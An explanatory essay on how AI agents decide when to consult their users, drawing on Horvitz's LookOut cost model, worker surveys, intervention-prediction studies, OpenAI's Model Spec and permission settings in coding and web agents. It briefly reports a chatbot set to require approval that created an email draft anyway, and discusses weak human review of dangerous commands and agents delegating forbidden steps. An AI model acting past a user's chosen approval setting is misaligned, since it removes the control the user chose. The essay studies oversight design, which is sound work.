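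Programming suits the supervision of agents unusually well. As Anthropic pointed out in February, programmers can test, compare and review an agent's work before they release it, while in other fields checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. A programmer who sees the agent going wrong can usually stop it and restore the files. A lettings manager can also stop her agent, but she can't undo a wrong notice it has already sent to a tenant.

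## Software that predicts when to involve the user

An agent that can't recall a notice letter once it's sent should ask the lettings manager before sending it, but it needn't ask before looking up a date in the lease. Coding tools handle such differences partly with fixed rules and partly with a second AI model that reviews commands. Office work is harder to sort this way because the same button sends both harmless and harmful emails. Some software instead tries to predict when a person would want to be consulted, based on the expected harm from a mistake, the kind of task, or how people have behaved before. These methods are better at estimating what someone probably wants than at estimating the stakes.

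### The cost of a wrong guess

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, developed the basic method for LookOut, an email assistant that ran inside Outlook, the company's email and calendar program. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut estimated the probability that someone opening a message would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or filled in an appointment for them to edit.

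The probability came from a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of which called for the calendar. How high the probability should be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a 70% chance of being right is enough for opening a calendar window but far too low for evicting someone.

So Horvitz also gave each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action (in the cost model of checking, *p* was the chance of an error). Then the average results of acting and of doing nothing are

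acting = *p*·*u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(act, unwanted)

doing nothing = *p*·*u*(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(nothing, unwanted).

The software should act when the first is larger. Call the benefit of a wanted action *b*, which is *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(nothing, wanted). Call the harm of an unwanted one *h*, which is *u*(nothing, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted). The two averages are equal when

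*p* = *h* / (*h* + *b*),

and above that threshold the software should act. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the software should be 90% sure.

The threshold depends on the situation as well as the action. An unrequested calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the threshold rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because then they lose more if the software fails to help.

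The software can also ask the user, a third option with its own utilities. A question wastes a little of the user's time if they wanted the action anyway, but it is much better than an unwanted action. There are then usually two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The software does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

Suppose the manager's agent has drafted an email about the window cleaners and is 80% sure that she would want it sent as it stands. With invented utilities, the choice looks like this:

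| | She wants it sent | She doesn't | Average at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The agent should send the email. Suppose instead that it has drafted a notice letter, and that sending an unwanted notice has a utility of 0 rather than 0.6. With everything else unchanged, the average for sending falls to 0.80, below the 0.88 for asking, so the agent should ask. It is as sure of what she wants as before, but the upper threshold has risen from 67% to 89% because a mistake would be worse.

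The lower threshold stays at 33% because it is the point where asking becomes better than doing nothing, and neither option risks sending an unwanted letter. If the agent had no way to ask, it should still send the notice, since 0.80 is better than 0.60.

This arithmetic assumes that the manager answers correctly. Suppose she approves every letter she wants but stops only a share *c* of those she would reject on a careful reading. Asking is then worth 0.72 + 0.16*c* on average, so she must stop more than half of the unwanted letters for asking to be better than sending. If she stopped only about 14%, like the paid testers who reviewed dangerous commands, asking would be worth 0.74, and under the model the agent would send the letters without consulting her.

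Few landlords would accept that, even though it follows from the numbers. It is better to change the question so that she can answer it well, for instance by showing the date in the letter next to the date in the lease.

Horvitz also suggested that uncertain software should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The manager's agent could likewise finish the notice and leave it in her drafts folder. She would lose only the second it takes to press "send", although nothing would force her to read the notice first.

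Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read long messages before accepting help with them, so LookOut waited before offering any. If the user ignored the offer, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help.

LookOut learned from users' email how likely they were to want its help, but it didn't learn how bad an error would be for them. Its designers supplied default utilities, and users could change these or set the two thresholds directly. That was good enough when the worst likely outcome was an unwanted calendar window. An agent that sends letters and pays bills would need a different estimate of how bad an error would be for each action, and Horvitz's equations don't specify how to make that estimate.

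### What workers say a task needs

One possible shortcut is to look up how much human involvement people want in each kind of task. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on a computer. They also had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, which the researchers designed for the study:

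| Level | Role of the human |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the AI handles the task alone |
| H2 | A little input, to get the best from the AI |
| H3 | An equal partner, and together they do better than either alone |
| H4 | Input that the AI needs to complete the task |
| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the AI can't function |

Shao and colleagues report that, for 47.5% of tasks, workers preferred a higher level of human agency than experts thought technically necessary. The two groups chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks, and workers chose a lower level for the remaining quarter or so.

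But the survey question was about how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is not quite the same as how much workers would prefer. A worker who would like to hand off her invoices, but expects an AI to get them wrong, should answer that a lot of collaboration is needed. Such distrust was common among workers who voiced worries about AI at work, 45% of whom mentioned its accuracy or reliability.

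A separate question did ask how much people wanted an AI to do the whole task for them, and for 46.1% of tasks the average answer was positive. So software that used the five levels to decide when to consult someone would rely on a mixture of what people want and what they thought AI could do in early 2025, and the second part goes out of date quickly. The experts' estimates are ageing too. Mathematicians were one of only two occupations they placed mainly at H5, and that placement already looks dated.

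The survey also provides little information about stakes. One question asked how much a task involved "dealing with uncertainty or making high-stake decisions", and the answers are hard to interpret because the question combines two things. The lettings manager's notice letter involves high stakes but little uncertainty, so she could justify almost any rating. Respondents who thought a task needed at least moderate collaboration could also tick a reason saying that it involved high-stakes decisions they would like to control.

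Shao and colleagues found that interpersonal communication distinguished the tasks at H5 in the workers' ratings, while communication and specialist knowledge distinguished them in the experts' ratings. This is slight evidence that stakes aren't the main reason people want to stay closely involved, though a clearer question about stakes might have changed the result.

Editing was the only occupation in which workers mainly chose H5. Few editors make decisions as grave as a doctor's, so this seems to fit less well with high stakes than with what writers told interviewers about wanting to control their own sentences.

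Even with a perfect question, the kind of task would be a poor guide to what one person wants. Shao and colleagues calculated that differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much people wanted automation, after allowing for factors such as income, experience and attitudes to AI. The figure was about 40% for the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings, but the researchers had picked those tasks because people agreed about them and held strong views, which almost guarantees a higher figure. The survey of programmers who use coding agents also found far more variation between developers than between activities.

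A job title also doesn't show who has the power to decide. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who use AI at work. The doctors among them weighed an AI's suggestions and made the final decision, but the bankers had to tell customers about loan decisions that software had already made. Asking a doctor to confirm a diagnosis gives her a chance to correct it, but asking a banker to confirm a refusal he can't reverse would only waste his time. He needs an explanation to give the customer.

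### Learning from when people step in

Software could avoid some of these problems by learning from what people do instead of what they report. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each do 20 tasks with a web agent, an AI system that operates a browser. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, highlighted each click or entry before making it, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over.

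People often stepped in because the agent had clicked on the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. They also stepped in when the agent went against a preference they hadn't mentioned. Some realized they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one, which suggests that asking for every preference at the start wouldn't work. Some people stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo.

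Guo and colleagues measured how often each person stepped in, how much of the work they then did, how late in the task it happened, and whether they gave control back. They used these measures to sort the participants into four groups:

| Style | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Takeover | Steps in rarely and late, then finishes the task alone |
| Hands-on | Steps in often and trades control with the agent |
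| Hands-off | Lets the agent do nearly everything |
| Collaborative | Steps in briefly and early, then hands control back |

The four groups are better seen as handy descriptions than as types of person, because the study had only 20 participants and its clustering method was set to find four groups. The participants were also all aged 20 to 30.

Guo and colleagues then trained AI models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in. Each model received the task history, the current web page and the agent's proposed action, and output whether the agent should continue or ask the user. The researchers excluded the hands-off group, who never intervened, which left 1,247 steps for training and 251 steps from other tasks for testing.

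In the test, people had stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps. The published rates make it possible to work out how many questions each method would have asked, and how many would have come at a step where the person did intervene:

| Method | Questions | At the right step | Interventions missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 37 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the data | 16 | 8 | 29 | 85.3% |
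| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 29 | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 12 | 25 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 95 | 21 | 16 | 64.1% |
| Ask at every step | 251 | 37 | 0 | 14.7% |

The trained model was right 85.3% of the time, the same accuracy as a program that never asks the user anything. It missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

The abstract reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4%. These figures are percentage points, measured against the same models before training, when they performed very badly. Untrained Gemma would have asked at 222 of the 251 steps, so it mostly learned not to ask.

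Training did help in one respect. Gemma caught as many interventions as GPT-4o while asking barely a third as many questions. Guo and colleagues also scored each method on timing, penalizing early questions more the further they came before the right step. On that measure, Gemma scored 0.303 out of 1, practically the same as the 0.293 scored by Claude, which had no training on the data.

Which method is best depends on the stakes, and accuracy leaves these out. Suppose each question costs the user *k* and each missed intervention costs *m*. The total is then

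(number of questions)·*k* + (interventions missed)·*m*.

Based on the counts in the table, never asking is best if a missed intervention is less bad for the user than answering two questions. Trained Gemma is best when a missed intervention is as bad as two to about six questions, and Gemini when it is as bad as six to about ten. When it is worse than that, none of the models does better than asking at every step. If each question takes five seconds to answer, ten take less than a minute, and booking the wrong flight is much worse than losing that time.

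These limits are rough because they come from 37 interventions. They also hold only if people answer the 251st question as carefully as the first. The models are old, and a current one might predict better. But the arithmetic shows why a predictor that works well for browsing could be a bad choice for payments, even if it is equally accurate in both.

Guo and colleagues also trained separate versions for the different styles. These mostly did best on users of the matching style, but the version for hands-on users predicted the takeover group better than that group's own version did. The takeover group's data contained only 11 steps at which someone intervened. People who rarely step in give the software little to learn from, yet they may most need it to choose the right moment to involve them.

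The researchers tested their predictor in a working browser extension with 16 people, including four from the original study. The average rating for finishing faster than without an agent was 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for the earlier version. Across six questions, ratings were 36.8% higher.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the predictions were any good. The earlier version kept users watching every step, while the new one interrupted only occasionally, so people might have liked an agent that paused at random moments just as much. Nobody tested one. Most of the ratings for the two versions also came from different people. Nearly 60% of the tasks participants chose in the first round were information searches, where a missed intervention does little harm.

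### Written guidance for AI models

Current AI models can also judge when to ask the user, and their developers write guidance on how to do it. OpenAI published a revised version of its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models take more and more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover.

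Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Model Spec is now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new section of the Spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. LookOut had the same task, but the model has far more evidence than the text of one email and is given no explicit probabilities or utilities.

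In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blogger's comparison of the old and new versions, Mowshowitz (2026) describes guidance that the model should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when it sees a new opportunity they might want to take. The model should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. If a request is ambiguous, it should cover both meanings where it can.

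Following that last piece of advice can remove the need to ask a question. If the manager asks for "the letter about the deposit", the agent could draft one that returns the money and another that explains a deduction. She could probably choose between them faster than she could answer a question and wait for the letter. This doesn't work when the agent has to act rather than just write, since it can't both refund the deposit and keep it.

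The Spec covers some actions that requiring an agent to ask first wouldn't prevent on its own. OpenAI doesn't want a model to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, so an agent that has to ask before sending a letter couldn't have another program send it. The model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless its instructions explicitly say otherwise. The paid testers who approved dangerous commands may have assumed that nothing they did would have real effects.

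Users can switch off some of this protection, because OpenAI now lets them override the principle that models should control and communicate side effects. Previously, only OpenAI could change it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports that, according to the AI model Claude Opus, it made no practical difference. A good argument for the change is that someone who runs an agent in a disposable copy of a system doesn't need a report on every deleted file.

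According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document sets out principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's counterpart, its constitution for Claude, emphasises character and virtue. In the case of the notice letter, a model following OpenAI's approach would look for a principle that covers irreversible actions, and Anthropic's approach would rely on Claude to behave as a careful and considerate person would. Rules make it easier to tell whether a model did as its developer intended, but good character may be more useful in situations nobody foresaw.

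For decisions about when to ask, the difference is probably smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's guidance also depends on judgement. Under that guidance, the model should raise second thoughts "when appropriate", and guidance meant to cover every email can hardly be more exact. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. When the decision is whether to ask the user, the difficult cases are the ordinary ones, where an action is moderately important and the user probably wants it. Horvitz's model gives an exact answer in these cases, but someone must first make up the utilities it uses.

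The guidance also describes only what OpenAI is aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, quotes the company as acknowledging that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### When the text doesn't show the stakes

The classifier Cheng and colleagues proposed had a weakness common to models that see only a message's text: it could miss what was at stake. Suppose a tenant writes to the lettings office, "Is it all right if I'm out by the 30th instead?" A model that had only the text would probably treat this short, friendly message as routine, but answering "yes" might release the tenant from a month's rent.

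An agent that could read the lease would do better, which is a good reason for OpenAI's new guidance on context. But some relevant facts may not be in any file. For example, the agent wouldn't know if the landlord had told the manager on the phone that a buyer was coming to see the flat, which would make an early departure welcome.

If the agent can't tell which messages are serious, it can still use the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its reply would be wrong in 10% of cases. Among 100 routine-looking messages, a wrong reply costs $5 for 95 of them and $2,000 for the other five. The average loss from replying without asking is then

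0.10·(0.95·$5 + 0.05·$2,000) ≈ $10.50

per message. If a question costs the manager $1 of her time, the agent should ask about all 100, provided that she usually catches the wrong replies. It can't justify acting alone on the ground that most such messages are harmless, because nearly all of the expected loss comes from the five that aren't.

If the agent could identify those five, it would ask only five questions. For each of the other 95, replying without asking loses 50 cents on average, less than a question costs. Knowing the stakes would therefore spare her 95 interruptions. An agent that doesn't know them must either interrupt her constantly or take risks she can't see.

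### When a user's wishes are a bad guide

Even a perfect prediction of what someone wants can lead to a bad result. In Horvitz's model, if a furious manager tells her agent to send an angry email, the probability that she wants it sent is 100%, so asking her first can't be better than sending it.

OpenAI's revised Spec uses the angry email as an example, but handles it differently. The model can point out that the user might regret the email and help them think it over. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of that regret as "a decision the user has already made", so the manager still makes the final decision.

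This seems a sensible compromise. Answering one question takes her a few seconds, and an email to a tenant's solicitor may be impossible to take back. But an agent that queried every sharp sentence would become tiresome, and she may have excellent reasons to be angry. By the same reasoning, the agent would also check with her when she is calm and about to approve something she hasn't read, which is likely to happen much more often.

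Predictors that learn from past behaviour handle this badly. Guo and colleagues' training data record when people stepped in, but not when they should have. If the manager has never noticed a wrong date in a letter, there is no record of her objecting to one, and the software learns that she doesn't need to see dates.

The experiment with dangerous commands is an extreme example, because the testers approved about 86% of them. A model trained on those sessions could predict approval every time and match the testers' decisions on about 86% of the dangerous commands, but it would let through every command that a careful person would have stopped. Developers could avoid this by training on expert-checked cases or on records of what later went wrong, but both are harder to collect than approval clicks.

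The loss may also fall on someone other than the user, while Horvitz's utilities measure what is good for the user. If the manager is happy to send a notice on doubtful grounds, the agent has no reason to ask her anything, and the tenant loses a home. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI wants its models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and consider the circumstances of the people affected. A model that follows this would sometimes raise a point the manager would rather not hear, which it couldn't learn to do from data on when she likes to be interrupted.

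### The price of one more question

All these problems are reasons to ask more often, but Guo and colleagues note that agents already interrupt people too often with unnecessary requests for confirmation. Horvitz warned in 1999 about "potentially bothering a user needlessly", and his model accounts for this by giving asking a question a lower utility than taking an action the user wants.

The model's penalty for asking the user is probably too low for an agent that asks all day, because the model treats each decision separately. In the experiment on coding agents, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over 50 or more prompts. If fatigue caused the whole drop, each prompt lowered the rate by roughly a quarter of a percentage point.

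Suppose the manager still has letters to review today in which errors would cost $2,000 on average if she let them all through. A question that lowers her catch rate by 0.24 percentage points then adds

0.0024·$2,000 = $4.80

to her expected losses, on top of the $1 of time it takes to answer. An agent that counted only the dollar would ask far too much. The hidden cost is also highest in the morning, when all the important letters are still to come. An agent that has a trivial question at nine o'clock should therefore make its best guess or save the question for the end of the day.

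## Controls that let users set how much the AI does

Instead of leaving the agent to guess when to consult her, the lettings manager could tell it. She could switch off its suggestions while she writes, edit its plan before it starts, or let it send routine emails without asking. Such settings can draw on things she knows and the software doesn't. But setting them takes effort, and the available figures suggest that many people choose very broad ones. The main designs ask for different amounts of attention at different times:

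| Control | What the user sets | When | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Whether suggestions appear, for a whole document or one function | At any time | A click, and remembering to switch back |
| Suggestions that need action | Each word or phrase | Throughout the writing | High |
| Shared plan | The steps the agent will follow | Before work starts | One careful reading |
| Approval prompt | Yes or no to one action | Just before the action | Small each time, but it adds up |
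| Standing rule | What the agent may do without asking | Once, in advance | Almost none afterwards |

### Switches and suggestions that need action

Two kinds of switch came up in the interviews for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*. The first turns off all suggestions in a document. One writer, for example, described a side panel that could stay closed during concentrated work. The second turns off a single function. A novelist who breaks grammatical rules on purpose wanted to stop the AI from correcting these choices without losing the rest of its help.

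Reza and colleagues reviewed 109 papers and found no system that let writers turn off one kind of correction in normal use. Many tools waited for the writer to ask for help, which prevents interruptions but doesn't give the writer that control. Word processors have long let people turn off particular grammar checks, so the obstacle is hardly technical.

On/off switches are better for helping users concentrate or suiting their tastes than for handling differences in stakes. If a manager turns off all suggestions to concentrate on a notice letter, she also loses any warning about a wrong date. It would be safer for the AI to hold its warnings until she has finished.

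*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025), by contrast, describes two prototypes in which the writer has to keep acting. In the first, the writer asks a chatbot for a revision and then writes the chatbot's reply herself, using buttons that predict the next few words, as on a phone. In the paper's example, an imaginary Wikipedia editor wants a more engaging introduction to an article about a book. The buttons offer "revolutionary" and "groundbreaking". She recognises this as empty praise and reads the rest of the article to find out what is interesting about the book. The second prototype highlights words the writer might change and hints at alternatives, but she makes every edit herself.

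Arnold and Kim propose measuring such designs by an amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = information in the system's output ÷ information in the user's input.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so someone who approves a 200-word letter with a click adds at most one bit to the original request. Someone who writes the same letter by choosing among three suggestions for each word adds up to about 1.6 bits per word, or about 317 bits in total.

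The user's input also depends on how predictable the user is. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so an average answer carries only

−0.97·log₂(0.97) − 0.03·log₂(0.03) ≈ 0.19 bits.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so by the same calculation an average answer to a plan contributes 0.96 bits, about five times as much. The measure captures how much people influence the result but not how well they choose, since someone who decides by tossing a coin contributes a full bit.

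The prototypes are less efficient by design. Arnold and Kim had tried them only informally, with a few other people, and found them useful for trimming and clarifying sentences but not for larger revisions. A writer can also tap the first button repeatedly without thinking. For a notice letter, it would make more sense to require action only in the few places where an error would be serious, such as the tenant's name and the leaving date.

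### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five roles that a user can have:

| Role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request, and may suggest actions but not take them unasked | Plans and directs all the work |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan, divides up tasks and can take over at any time |
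| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent or requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Lists in advance the actions that need approval, then allows or refuses them |
| Observer | Does everything | Reads a log and can shut the agent down |

The essay argues that developers can choose the user's role separately from the agent's abilities. For example, a very capable agent can still consult its user before every action, and a weak one can work alone on a simple task. The essay recommends the operator role for high-stakes expert work and the approver role for work that involves many minor decisions. These recommendations agree with common sense, but they rest on argument and examples, not a user study. The essay also allows that human involvement may make the result worse when the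 material is too complex for the user to follow, an exception that the cost model predicts.

These roles describe how a developer has built an agent, but the manager needs several of them in one afternoon. She could be an observer for the email about the window cleaners and an operator for the notice letter. A developer could let the manager pick a role for each task, but she would then have to choose dozens of times a day.

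### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a working agent from Microsoft Research that combines several of these roles. The agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. It first writes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. The user can then pause the agent or take over its browser at any point.

Before the agent acts, the software checks whether the action needs approval. The developers labelled every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. The effect of a click depends on the button, so an AI model judges each one. Users can also list the websites the agent may visit, and it must ask before going anywhere else.

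The researchers tested the agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with another AI model playing the user. The agent completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for solving each question, which real users rarely have. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but that figure understates the user's effort, because the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and, in 18% of tasks, gave the final answer itself.

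Twelve people used Magentic-UI for an hour. They had it order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Magentic-UI scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the twelve said they would like to use it frequently. Participants often edited the plans to add their own preferences. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two others preferred more approvals than were needed. No single threshold for approval would have suited everyone, which is a good reason to let users adjust it.

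The controls did less to prevent mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports results from what appear to be the same sessions. People working with the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve. Approval prompts could hardly have helped with the aquarium task, because reading a price and doing a sum are not irreversible actions. Users could also edit the plan and take over the browser, but they still had to notice a mistake to correct it.

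In a later study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study was small, but it suggests that explaining an AI's work to users could also make them more confident in its mistakes.

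Letting users help with the planning may not solve this problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plans for everyday tasks such as itineraries and currency transactions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that taking part in planning doesn't help people trust an agent to the right degree.

### What people do with permission settings

Standing rules need the least attention from users. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written one that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any use of a language interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python program can also do things like delete files.

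Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. About 97% of rule writers had a very broad rule if the shares are of all active users, and about half did if the shares are of rule writers only. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

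Some broad permission rules may be sensible, even if they look careless. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where a broad rule can do little damage, and 56.1% wanted finer controls over what an agent may do or use. People may write broad rules because narrow ones are tedious to write and soon fail to cover the next command.

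People without software backgrounds did the reverse in Yan's experiment. Before the simulated day began, 35 of them chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

When the agent asked the rule writers for approval, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond their request, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Some of this gap arises because the rule writers who objected most had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But the rule writers also blocked less of the agent's overreach overall, by 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

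The rules that users wrote cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. These users took 129 seconds in total, including the time spent writing rules, compared with 142 for those without rules, but this difference could be due to chance. They felt just as much in control as those without rules.

It isn't clear why they approved more. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. The four categories were also very broad, so choosing "never" could have blocked something useful. But every attempt to read private information went beyond the request, and 23 of the 35 still chose "ask" for that category. They couldn't have known beforehand what the attempts would be like, which is a general problem with setting rules for cases you haven't seen.

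### How a choice carries over

A standing rule usually names a kind of action, such as sending an email, and leaves out how much depends on it. Suppose the manager tires of approving emails about window cleaners and lets the agent send any email to a tenant. With 200 emails a month and ten cents of her time per approval, she saves $20. But two of the 200 are serious notices. If one in twenty such notices contains an error that would cost $5,000, and she would have caught four errors in five, the rule adds

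2·0.05·0.8·$5,000 = $400

to her expected losses each month. She made the decision while thinking about window cleaners, and nothing prompts her to reconsider it when the stakes change. A rule limited to maintenance notices would have kept nearly all of the saving.

Permissions can also outlast the task that prompted them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when reopened. Of the 21 research systems they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two others turned individual decisions into lasting policy and gave users no way to prevent or reverse this.

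Claude Code's automatic review mode ignores the broadest rules allowing commands to run, but those rules apply again as soon as the user leaves that mode. This could surprise a careful person who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally, because switching to manual approval may bring back an old rule that lets every Python command run without a prompt or an automatic check.

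### People who never choose

A default setting determines how much the AI does for users who never change it. When Anthropic made automatic review the default, it switched new sessions to that mode for users on the affected plans who had never set one, and notified them. Users who had chosen another default might be asked whether to switch, and those with a pinned default kept it.

Some people who had never set a mode presumably liked approving each action and had no reason to change the setting, so their settings looked the same as those of people who had never thought about it. The new default is probably safer for someone who clicks "yes" to everything, given how few dangerous commands the paid testers stopped, but a careful reviewer who misses the notice loses a control they were using. A default also applies to both harmless and serious work unless the developer builds in exceptions.

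### Setting or predicting

The manager can act on facts that aren't in any file, for example that one tenant's solicitor looks for mistakes in every letter. She also has some right to decide how much of her own work to hand over, even if a predictor would choose more efficiently. And she can read and change a rule she wrote, which is harder to do with a prediction.

When software predicts a user's permission decisions, she doesn't have to foresee every case. Prediction can also help when she is tired or has forgotten a rule she set earlier. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people make these decisions so that software could make them on users' behalf.

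Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as consent to the same action in future, since the user may have been tired or facing a deadline. It seems better for software to estimate facts about the task, such as who will receive a letter and whether it can be recalled, and let the user decide how much those facts matter.

Software can also undermine a setting if it predicts what the user wants and hides the prediction. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking. It explained that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but they had chosen to be asked, and the only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it.

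Neither approach protects the tenant, so someone else has to limit what the manager can choose. Claude Code lets an organisation's administrators add actions that automatic review must never approve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates capping how independently an agent may act. A lettings company could similarly forbid its AI agents to send eviction notices without human review. The rule should require an effective review, because a manager who approves a notice without reading it does not protect the tenant.

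### One design for the email and the notice letter

The software can combine user settings with prediction. It could propose a level of involvement for each task, explain why in a line or two, and let the manager change the level for that task only.

For the email about the window cleaners, it might propose sending without review after a ten-minute delay, on the grounds that the email mentions no money or legal deadline and a second email could correct a mistake. The proposal is sensible because, by the cost model, reviewing such an email isn't worthwhile. But the manager remembers that one tenant has complained about workers arriving unannounced, so she changes the level to "show me first". The next email starts again from the usual proposal, so her change doesn't slow down other emails.

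For the notice letter, the software might propose that she enter the leaving date herself before it shows her a draft. It would explain that the letter has legal effect, that she can't recall it, and that the date depends on a clause in the lease. Meanwhile the agent works out its own date, and warns her if the two differ. If she gets the date wrong once in 200 letters and the agent once in 20, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only

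0.005·0.05 = 0.00025

of letters, or one in 4,000. Unlike ordinary proofreading, this comparison doesn't depend on her staying alert through a well-written page. It works less well if an ambiguous clause misleads them both, and it can't show whether she has good grounds for the notice.

If she is in a hurry, she could choose to read and approve a finished draft instead, but only for this letter. The company's limit would stop her from sending it unread. Choices that expire keep a decision made in a hurry from becoming a permanent rule, but they also make her repeat herself. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as one covering a single recipient. Here it might offer to send maintenance notices without review and keep asking about other emails.

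Reviewing the proposals would take some attention too. Suppose the manager has 40 tasks a day, reads each proposal in two seconds, and needs ten seconds to choose a level herself. If she changes one proposal in ten, she spends two minutes a day on them, compared with nearly seven if she sets every level herself.

The design's weakness is that she may not notice a wrong proposal. If the software treats the tenant's question about leaving early as routine, she might accept this because its proposals are usually right. Giving reasons could make the problem worse, just as displaying assumptions made people more confident in wrong answers. Stating facts she can check would help, as would mentioning what the software has no record of, such as her phone calls with the landlord. Developers could test the design in a trial by deliberately proposing too little involvement for a few important letters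 and counting how many managers increase it.
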